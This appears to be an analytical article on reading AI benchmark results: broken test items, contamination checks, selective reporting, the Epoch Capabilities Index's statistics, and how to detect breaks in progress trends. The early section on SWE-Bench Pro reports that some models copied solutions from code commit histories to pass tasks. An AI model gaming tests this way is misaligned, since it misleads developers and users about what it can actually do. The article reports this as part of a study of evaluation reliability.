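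The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed about 587 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Weak tests explain some of these passes. OpenAI found tasks whose tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, and the AI-assisted review put about 30 tasks in that category. That leaves at least 26 that the model passed even though the prompt was misleading or the tests required something the prompt didn't mention. The model could have guessed well or remembered solutions, and the audit could have labelled some sound tasks as broken.

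Copying could also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record every past change to the code. Finding an answer this way takes some skill at searching, but it doesn't show that the model can fix the software.

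Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including audit results, hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. That score would be especially useful for judging a large gain. If a model gains ten points on the full benchmark but only two on the cleaner subset, most of the gain came from tasks that the auditors distrust.

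### New, private and altered questions

The oldest remedy for contamination is a twin test, a new set of questions written to match the old ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes how Recht and colleagues built one in 2019 for ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models' ranking hardly changed. If researchers had mainly fitted their models to the old photographs, the most heavily tuned models should have lost the most accuracy. The nearly uniform drop is better explained by the new photographs being slightly harder.

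In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models of the time showed little sign of this.

A twin test can detect when a model recalls particular questions, but it may miss what the model learned from very similar ones. The contaminated model kept its whole gain on the held-out half of MuSR, which was effectively a perfect twin. A private test set has the same weakness if its questions resemble public ones, and outsiders can't easily check it for errors. OpenAI addresses this in GDPval, its test of professional work, by having experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade them, which costs more than collecting tasks from the web.

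Another approach is to check when each task was published, since a model can't have memorised a task that first appeared after its training data ended. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, sorted contest problems by publication date and found that some DeepSeek models did much worse on problems published after a certain point. OpenAI applied the same principle when it built an extra cybersecurity test for GPT-6 Astra from recent vulnerabilities. Recent tasks may also be harder, so the fairest comparison is whether a suspect model's score falls more than other models' scores do. The tasks also become less useful once newer models have trained on them.

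Another option is to alter the questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, An and colleagues, March 2026) tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. The answering model never saw the questions directly. In the baseline condition, another copy of the same model relayed each question as faithfully as it could. In the noisy conditions, one to nine copies each deleted some useful information, rewrote the question and added irrelevant material, and the answering model received all their versions together.

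Song and colleagues reasoned that damaging a question shouldn't help a model that works out the answer. If it does help, scattered clues may have triggered a memory of the original question. With eight noisy relays, 10 of the 12 models scored above their own baselines. With nine, 180 answers across all models changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong, a net gain of 5.3 points. One model gained 26 points in its best condition, far more than chance would normally produce on 100 questions.

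But the noisy conditions had more relays as well as more noise. Nine relays that each delete different details may together preserve the whole question, and nine different wordings may help a model understand it. The only comparison with equal numbers of relays is between one faithful relay and one noisy one, and there the noise lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, as expected on a clean benchmark. The anomalies therefore show that scores depend on how a question reaches the model, to a degree that varies greatly between models. They can't prove contamination, which would require a baseline with nine faithful relays and a repeat of the experiment on questions no model could have seen.

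Spiesberger and colleagues recommend the simpler check of reporting a second benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. Choosing that benchmark is difficult. For each of ten abilities, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, disabled the roughly 1% of a model's weights in certain layers that mattered most for that ability, then measured how far its benchmark scores fell. Scores on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, depended most on recalling knowledge and understanding how things in a passage relate to each other, and only moderately on quantitative reasoning. The study covers only three small models, but it raises doubts about the construct validity of familiar tests, meaning how well they measure the abilities they are supposed to measure. A gain may fail to appear on a second mathematics test simply because the two tests require different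 abilities.

### Selective reporting and the evidence against widespread gaming

Suppose a model gains ten points on four of 20 benchmarks and nothing on the other 16. Its average gain is two points, but a launch table with only those four benchmarks and one of the others would show an average gain of eight, even if every score is accurate. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier study, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, for evidence that selective disclosure and private testing can distort public rankings.

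Readers also seldom learn how much of a test appeared in a model's training data. Zhang et al. examined 30 models in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* and found that the developers of only nine had published figures on this overlap or released the training data so that others could measure it.

If developers often gamed benchmarks or picked their best results, models should look more capable on the tests that developers report than on those they don't. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) checked this with a statistical model that places results from many benchmarks on one capability scale. It compared nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported with ten that none had. All dated from 2024 or later, so that the two groups would be similar in difficulty.

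Models scored 0.12 units higher on the advertised benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the frontier's rate of about 0.55 units a year. The researchers then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. On average, about 22% of the random divisions gave a difference at least as large, so the result was not statistically significant.

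This is good evidence that most recent progress doesn't come from gaming benchmarks, which would have produced a much larger difference. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because the difference would have had to reach roughly four to six months of progress to be statistically significant, judging from the reported probabilities. The comparison also averages over many models, so it could miss one heavily tuned model. A benchmark counted as "optimized-for" if a developer had reported it even once, which is weak evidence that the developer had trained for it. Training on near-equivalents of test questions could also have raised scores on both groups of benchmarks alike.

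### Do rankings survive when scores do not?

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt accepts most of the complaints about benchmarks but points out that models have often ranked in the same order on different datasets, even when their scores differed. In an extreme test, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as possible. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

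Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models. ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, whereas language models have been prepared for a test in different and mostly unknown ways. He warns that a worse model may score higher because it "simply crammed better for the test". He proposes giving all the models the same task-specific training before testing them, and his group's train-before-test study examined how well this works on 61 models and 24 benchmarks.

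According to a summary on the site Papernotes, the extra training in that study raised the average agreement between rankings from a Kendall's tau of 0.52 to 0.76. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there were no ties, two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of pairs before the training and 88% after it, so unequal preparation explains about half of the disagreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), a smaller study, found a similar improvement between two mathematics tests with a method that needs no training examples. The scores in launch tables, however, have not been adjusted in either way.

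Rankings can also change when the leading models stay the same. Hardt notes that adding weak models to a benchmark that combines many tasks can reorder the top models. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) studied a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences between pairs of answers. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor moved one model from 19th place to fourth, although most models moved only one to seven places.

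A stable ranking can show only that a new model is better. To show a step change, the size of its lead must also hold up on a new test. Leads largely held up on the new ImageNet test. If every model lost between 11 and 14 points, no gap changed by more than three points, so a ten-point lead would have remained at least seven. We can't assume the same for language models. If two equally capable models take MuSR and only one has trained on near-equivalents of the test, the 20-point gap between them will reappear on any closely matched test but may disappear on the next benchmark.

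## How do evaluators check that a gain holds across many benchmarks?

Averaging each model's scores is the simplest way to combine results from many benchmarks, but it can easily mislead when the models took different tests. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one. A new model scores 60% on the medium test and 20% on a hard one, and has no result for the easy test. The new model scores ten points higher on the only test they share, but its average is 40%, compared with 70% for the old model.

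Missing results like these are normal. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

An average also depends on how hard the tests are. A model that gains 30 points on one hard test and nothing on five saturated ones gains only five points on average. When several tests measure nearly the same skill, the average gives that skill extra weight, so an average of four coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark mostly measures coding.

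### Capability, difficulty and slope

Ho and colleagues deal with missing results and unequal difficulty by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is, both on one scale. Their approach resembles item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Here the AI models are the test-takers, and each whole benchmark plays the part of a question. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

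$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%.

The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. If all of a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on LessWrong, describes the trade-off in designing a 1,000-question test. If the questions are similar in difficulty, the test is very sensitive to differences in capability, but only within a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves fewer questions at each level, so the results are noisier.

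The next table shows how a model's scores on three benchmarks, all with a slope of 0.1, change when its capability rises from 150 to 155.

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Expected score before | Expected score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 |
| 150 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 180 | 4.7% | 7.6% | 2.8 |

By the ten-point rule, the same improvement would be a step change on the middle benchmark and ordinary progress on the other two. The slope matters as much as the difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, with the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. When capability rises from 145 to 150, the expected score rises from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

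The equation can also be used to estimate a capability gain from a rise in score. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a rise from 50% to 60% implies a capability gain of about 4 points, and a rise from 85% to 95% implies one of about 12. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 capability points a year, the first gain would represent three and a half months of progress and the second more than ten months.

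### How the values are fitted

Nobody observes capability, difficulty or slope directly, so Ho and colleagues look for the values that best reproduce the scores. They start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, which gives an expected score of 50% everywhere. A program then adjusts all the values together to minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The program usually finishes within seconds.

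Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one model has scores on benchmarks A and B and another has scores on B and C, the shared benchmark B lets evaluators compare the two models, and also compare A with C. This works better with many such links, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with three or fewer scores. They gave the program no information about release dates or computing power. The steady rise in capability they found over time therefore comes from the scores, not from an assumption.

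Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves every expected score unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

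Ho and colleagues checked whether these numbers predict anything beyond benchmark scores by comparing them with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, so that figure could easily be luck.

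The estimates are less reliable for new, hard benchmarks on which almost every model scores near zero. Such scores show that a test is hard but not how hard, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests. When a later model scores well on one, it may therefore look more capable than it is until more good scores lower the estimated difficulty.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

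Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, mentions nearly 40 benchmarks. The current list in *Included benchmarks* has 59, with index values for 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. For the other 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, it relies on developer-reported scores.

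This mixture reduces the effect of selective reporting. A developer can leave a poor result out of its launch table, but Epoch AI and the independent leaderboards publish their results, good or bad. The mixture doesn't protect the index against developers who train their models towards the tests. Epoch acknowledges that the index may overestimate such models, and sees some evidence that the practice is more common among open-weight models, which anyone can download.

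Before fitting the index, Epoch rescales the scores so that random guessing is expected to score zero and, if it knows what share of a test is faulty, the highest attainable score is 100%. The old FrontierMath Tier 4 had an error rate of 40%, so GPT-5.5's 35.4% on that version becomes 59%. That is much closer to the 73% it reportedly scored on the corrected problems, but still 14 points short. To avoid this remaining discrepancy, Epoch uses only the corrected version for models tested on both.

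For each benchmark, Epoch uses a model's highest score across all reasoning efforts and all companies that serve it. Epoch previously scored each configuration separately, according to Aigazine's *Epoch AI updates capability index with stronger benchmarking method*. The new rule favours models that evaluators have tested in many configurations, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

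A model needs at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to enter Epoch's index, because scores near the ends contain little information about capability. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only the differences between index scores are meaningful. When the index began, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

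In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but Lewis's doubts about equal units apply to this index too. Those doubts matter most when comparing distant parts of the scale. The choice of curve can distort the gap less when the two models were released a few months apart.

### The Bayesian fit

On 4 November 2026, Epoch changed how it fits the index. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. It uses the same equation for the expected score, but produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the scores, instead of looking for the single best set. A model's published ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

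Each set contains a value for every model, so an evaluator can count the sets in which one model's value is higher than another's. This is more informative than checking whether the two models' intervals overlap. If both models were tested on the same benchmarks, an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty shifts both capability estimates in the same direction, so much of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

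The Bayesian method also needs an assumption about how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch uses a beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

where $\mu$ is the expected score and $\sigma_b$ is the noise of benchmark $b$ at an expected score of 50%. If $\sigma_b$ is 0.1, typical scores stray by 10 points when the expected score is 50%, and by 4.4 points when it is 95%.

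Scores near 95% vary less than scores near 50%, but they measure capability less precisely. With a slope of 0.1, a score 10 points above or below 50% changes the implied capability by about 4 points. A score 4.4 points below 95% lowers it by about 7 points, and a score 4.4 points above 95% raises it by about 21.

### The problem of perfect scores

A score of exactly 100% is harder to handle, because no finite capability has an expected score of 100%, and a beta distribution can't assign a usable probability to it. Epoch therefore clips the scores, replacing 100% with 99.9% and 0% with 0.1%. The choice of replacement value matters because small differences near 100% are large in log-odds, where 99% is 4.6, 99.9% is 6.9 and 99.99% is 9.2.

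*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) criticised the new index for this reason thirteen days after the change. Epoch has not replied under the LessWrong post, and its methodology page gives the 99.9% limit without explaining the choice.

Epoch's published formulas show how the problem arises. Suppose a model scores 50% on nine benchmarks whose difficulty matches its capability, and 100% on a tenth that is 20 points easier, where its expected score is 88%. All ten have a slope of 0.1 and a $\sigma_b$ of 0.1. With the benchmark values held fixed, the perfect score raises the model's most likely capability by the following amounts.

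| Value that replaces 100% | Rise in estimated capability |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 points |
| 99.9% | 1.8 points |
| 99.99% | 2.5 points |

In this example, the choice of limit changes the estimate by up to 1.5 points, or almost six weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace. The estimate could change more for a model with several perfect scores. In the real index, the effect would also depend on how many rivals had perfect scores and on how the difficulties and slopes changed in response.

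The limit also ignores the size of the test. A model that solves 40 out of 40 tasks could have a true success rate as low as 91%, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, whereas 1,000 out of 1,000 would leave very little doubt that the true rate is close to 100%. Epoch could avoid clipping by using a statistical method based on the number of tasks passed, which can treat a perfect result like any other. But Epoch would need to know the number of tasks behind every score, and the method would not suit benchmarks that give partial credit.

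Strong new models are the most likely to have perfect scores. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, two of the index's 59 benchmarks. This choice therefore has the largest effect on the index scores of models that might represent a step change.

### Why GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Lee gave Astra a value of 166, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol. On 11 November, Epoch AI announced a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra still held the previous record, which by then stood at 169.

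The extra three points most likely come from the new method, which Epoch had introduced a week earlier. New results for Astra may also have contributed. Because Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, a model's value can also shift when other models get new scores, but Epoch describes these shifts as slight.

The new treatment of noise could plausibly raise the estimated capability of a model like Astra, which had several scores near the top of the scale. Under the old method, a score three points above expectation counted the same whether the expected score was 50% or 95%. The Bayesian fit assumes less noise near the top, so the same three points are stronger evidence of higher capability at 95%.

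Such changes can happen even though the scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, because every other model's score can still move. Astra's lead over GPT-5 grew from 16 points to 19, or by almost a fifth, although neither model changed.

Fable 5.2 leads Astra by 5 points in the November values. Subtracting Astra's original 166 from Fable 5.2's 174 gives a lead of 8 points instead. The extra three points come from the revision of Astra's value, but would look like two and a half months of progress. Index values are comparable only if they come from the same fit, just as FrontierMath scores are comparable only if they come from the same version.

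Even within one fit, a small gap between two models may not reflect a real difference in capability. In a table that Epoch AI published before the change, OpenAI's o3 had a value of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5. If the intervals for Astra and Fable 5.1 were about as wide, Astra's original two-point lead was weak evidence that it was more capable.

### What a single number hides

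Lee also gives separate values for mathematics and software engineering.

| Model | General ECI | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | below 170 | 167 |

Astra's 170 means that it did as well on the mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. On a mathematics benchmark with a difficulty of 166 and a slope of 0.1, it would score 60%, compared with the 50% predicted from its general ECI. On a software benchmark with the same difficulty and slope, its 164 in software engineering would give 45%. Astra's first place in the general index doesn't show that it set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering.

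These domain indices rest on less evidence, since a model needs only two benchmarks in the domain on which its adjusted score is between 5% and 95%. The mathematics and software benchmarks are also part of the general index, so a high value in mathematics helps explain a high general value but doesn't independently confirm it. Epoch's cyber index is an exception because it includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

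A gain on one set of benchmarks may not appear on another. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 61 on its Intelligence Index, five points behind Fable 5.1. On its Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67, two points above Sol and three below Fable 5.1. Epoch had placed Astra four points above Sol and two above Fable 5.1 on its own index. Points on Epoch's index and the Intelligence Index aren't in the same units, but only Epoch's shows an overall gain over Sol. A claim that a model has improved "across the board" should be true on both.

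### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 when two benchmarks rank the models in the same order and are close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

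Much of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019, so two benchmarks with results from both years will agree overall even if they rank every pair of recent models differently. Epoch makes the same point about its figures and adds that some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common.

Researchers can also estimate how many separate abilities underlie the scores. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied this method to models with at least eight scores on benchmarks from 2023 or later. The first sum accounted for about half the variation. Its weights were all positive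 and fairly similar, as expected if it measured a general capability.

The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of vision and of the hardest mathematics. The five highest scorers on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch compared the components with those from random data of the same shape and found the second only borderline significant. Epoch also had to estimate missing scores from those of similar models, which probably makes the data look more orderly than they are.

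The Epoch article gives two possible reasons for the large first component. In a "deep" world, very different tasks depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. The article takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

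How far a reader can generalise from gains on several benchmarks depends on what caused them. If the model's general ability improved, gains on ten benchmarks suggest that it also got better at tasks nobody tested. If the gains came from work on particular skills, they only show improvement at the ten things tested, which the developer probably worked on.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models. Krakauer relates them to Spearman's *g*, the general factor psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But the models date from 2019 to 2025, and a six-year range would produce a strong common factor almost regardless of how the abilities are related.

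In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in an ordinary factor analysis of OpenLLM Leaderboard results appears to stand in for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests don't measure the same ability. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

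In Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, an AI model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its benchmark scores, with some measurement error. The dominant factor then disappears. The structured capabilities model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, after allowing for its complexity. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than a rival method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size. This is good evidence that a large first component doesn't prove that a single general ability exists. The method is harder to apply to frontier models because developers seldom publish their size.

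### What ten improved benchmarks are worth

If $n$ benchmarks all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten benchmarks and Epoch's median correlation of 0.73, the result is 1.3. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would hardly help, since even a thousand of them would be worth less than 1.4.

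A correlation of 0.73 is probably too high for this purpose, because it describes how models from different years rank, while a launch table reports gains from one release to the next. The relevant correlation is between gains on different benchmarks among releases of the same kind, ordinary or step. In the earlier example, 5% of releases were steps, and an 11-point gain on one benchmark made a step 52% likely. The next table shows, for several correlations, how likely a step is after an average gain of 11 points on ten such benchmarks.

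| Correlation between gains | Equivalent number of independent benchmarks | Probability of a step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.3 | 77% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.8% |
| 0 | 10 | Almost 100% |

By these figures, improvement on ten benchmarks counts as one to three independent confirmations of a step, unless the gains are almost unrelated. That can still be strong evidence, but the table covers only two explanations, an ordinary release and a step. If the developer also raised the reasoning effort or changed the harness for all ten tests, that one change could explain all ten gains, even if gains in earlier releases were only weakly correlated.

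Gains on ten benchmarks are much better evidence against chance than a gain on one. Each benchmark has its own questions, so if one benchmark's questions happen to favor the new model, the next benchmark's are no more likely to. If the model were no better than its predecessor, each comparison would have about a 50% chance of showing a gain, and all ten would show one about once in 1,000 times. This calculation doesn't hold if the developer picked the ten benchmarks from a longer list.

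## How is a break in the trend told from the trend itself?

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so some of that five-point gain was to be expected. The rest may be a break in the trend. One high score isn't enough to tell what kind of break, because that depends on how later models score.

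### Jumps in level and changes in slope

Progress can jump once and then continue at its old pace, or the pace itself can change. If the frontier followed the line $a+bt$ until a new model arrived at time $t_0$, a simple description of what happens afterwards is

$$y(t)=a+bt+J+c\,(t-t_0).$$

Here $J$ is the size of the jump in points, and $c$ is the change in slope in points per year. On release day the last term is zero, so the new model scores $J$ points above the old trend line, whatever the value of $c$.

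Suppose frontier scores had been rising 14 points a year and a new model scores 5 points above the trend line. The table shows where the frontier would later stand relative to that old line.

| What happens next | On release | 6 months later | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No better model appears | +5 | −2 | −9 |
| Progress continues at the old pace | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Progress continues at twice the old pace | +5 | +12 | +19 |

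After a lasting jump in level, frontier scores stay the same distance above the old trend line, while a steeper slope makes that distance grow. The slope may also have changed before the new model came out. At twice the old pace, the frontier would rise 5 points above the line in a little over four months without any jump.

Evaluators can convert a surplus into time by dividing it by the slope:

$$\text{months ahead}=12\times\frac{\text{points above the trend}}{\text{points per year}}$$

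Five points equal 4.3 months of progress at 14 points a year, but ten months at 6 points a year. The slope should be calculated only from models released before the new one, because including the new model pulls the line towards it and makes the surplus look smaller. AI Impacts, a research group that has studied sudden advances in other technologies, earlier used a similar measure, expressing each jump as a number of years of progress at the past rate.

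Slopes are often easier to measure than levels, because an error that shifts every model's result by the same amount leaves the slope unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's estimates of models' time horizons, the length of task they can complete. A systematic error in the human completion times could make every time horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. But the doubling time, which depends on the slope, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The slope might still be biased if the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

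### GPT-4's year at the top

GPT-4 is an example of a jump followed by a plateau. In the index values that Epoch AI used in September 2026, the March 2023 release of GPT-4 scored 126.2, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113.0 even in its later June 2023 version. The next record was 126.5, set by Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, so the frontier rose by 0.3 points in eleven and a half months.

Epoch later fitted a line to the ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 that were not reasoning models. (Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer.) GPT-4 was 3.2 points above that line on release, or about six months ahead. By the time Claude 3 Opus appeared, GPT-4 was 3 points below the line. The frontier for these models returned to the line in September 2024.

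Someone who took GPT-4's lead in March 2023 as a sign of faster progress would have expected far too much of the following year. It would also have been wrong to conclude in early 2024 that progress had stopped, since three more records followed between April and June. The size of the lead is uncertain, because the 90% interval for GPT-4's value runs from 120.8 to 130.1.

### Eight curves for the same data

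A series of record results can look like a jump, a bend or a smooth acceleration, depending on the curve fitted to it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of capability.

The measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index built from several benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon so that a constant doubling time appears as a straight line.

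| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $a+bt$ | Constant |
| Two separate lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Bent line | Straight, with at most one bend | Changes once, if at all |
| Line with a logarithmic term | $a+t(b+c\ln t)$ | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | $a+bt+ct^2$ | Rises by the same amount each year |
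| Power law | $a+b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | $a+be^{ct}$ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a+b/(t_0-t)$ | Grows without limit as a fixed date approaches |

A flexible curve will usually pass closer to past data than a straight line, even if the trend has not changed. Epoch therefore tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. For the Capabilities Index, it fitted each curve to data up to June 2024, measured the errors on later models, then added the next observation and repeated the process. It scored each curve mainly by its typical error on models released within six months of the last one used in the fit.

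They also prepared the data in four ways. One version kept only models that set a record on release, and another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave a value for every day, one by carrying the latest record forward and the other by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. This last method prevents frequent releases from looking like faster progress. The broad conclusions were the same in all four.

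To check how robust the top-ranked curve's lead was, Epoch removed one model, or a tenth of the daily data, at a time and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original top curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal statistical test.

Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and across those three, the two separate lines predicted best. The trend broke in both level and slope, because reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

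The result is stronger evidence that progress accelerated than it is of how progress accelerated. On each individual measure, several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Two lines imply a steady pace after the break, whereas an exponential or a hyperbola implies a pace that keeps rising. The two-line curve also benefited from hindsight, because the researchers knew in 2026 to fit a separate line to reasoning models, and a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that.

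The three measures also overlap. FrontierMath contributes to both the mathematics index and the Capabilities Index, and the Capabilities Index closely tracks METR's time horizons. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

A single straight line best predicted scores on WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests this may be because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, on such conditions. But WeirdML V2 had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real break.

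Epoch's explanation for the other three measures has a similar limit. These measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. The data also can't isolate the effect of reasoning itself, because over the same few months developers used more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning.

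### When did the break happen?

Epoch repeated the analysis for the Capabilities Index with data from 1 September 2026. The trend line for reasoning models rose by 14 points a year and the line for non-reasoning models by 6. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the old pace. The gap had grown to 8.3 points by the end of February 2025, when the non-reasoning line ends, whereas a jump with no change in slope would have left it at 4.7.

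An earlier Epoch analysis put the break in April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model. The dates differ largely because the earlier analysis fitted the whole frontier with a connected line that could change slope once but could not jump. The two lines in the September analysis, if extended backwards, meet in early February 2024, so a connected line fitted to the same records would tend to bend well before the jump.

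GPT-4's plateau shifts the bend in the same direction. The frontier began to rise again in the spring of 2024 without any reasoning models, from 126.5 in February to 130.0 in June, or about 11 points a year. In a single fit to the whole frontier, this recovery looks like the start of the faster period.

How large an acceleration appears also depends on where the trend line starts. The September analysis starts with GPT-4, which Epoch considers the first true frontier model in its standard data, while the two earlier analyses included a GPT-3.5 result from 2022. A line that starts with a model as strong as GPT-4 and then spans a plateau will be fairly flat. Adding a much weaker model from a year earlier would make the line steeper, so the later acceleration would look smaller.

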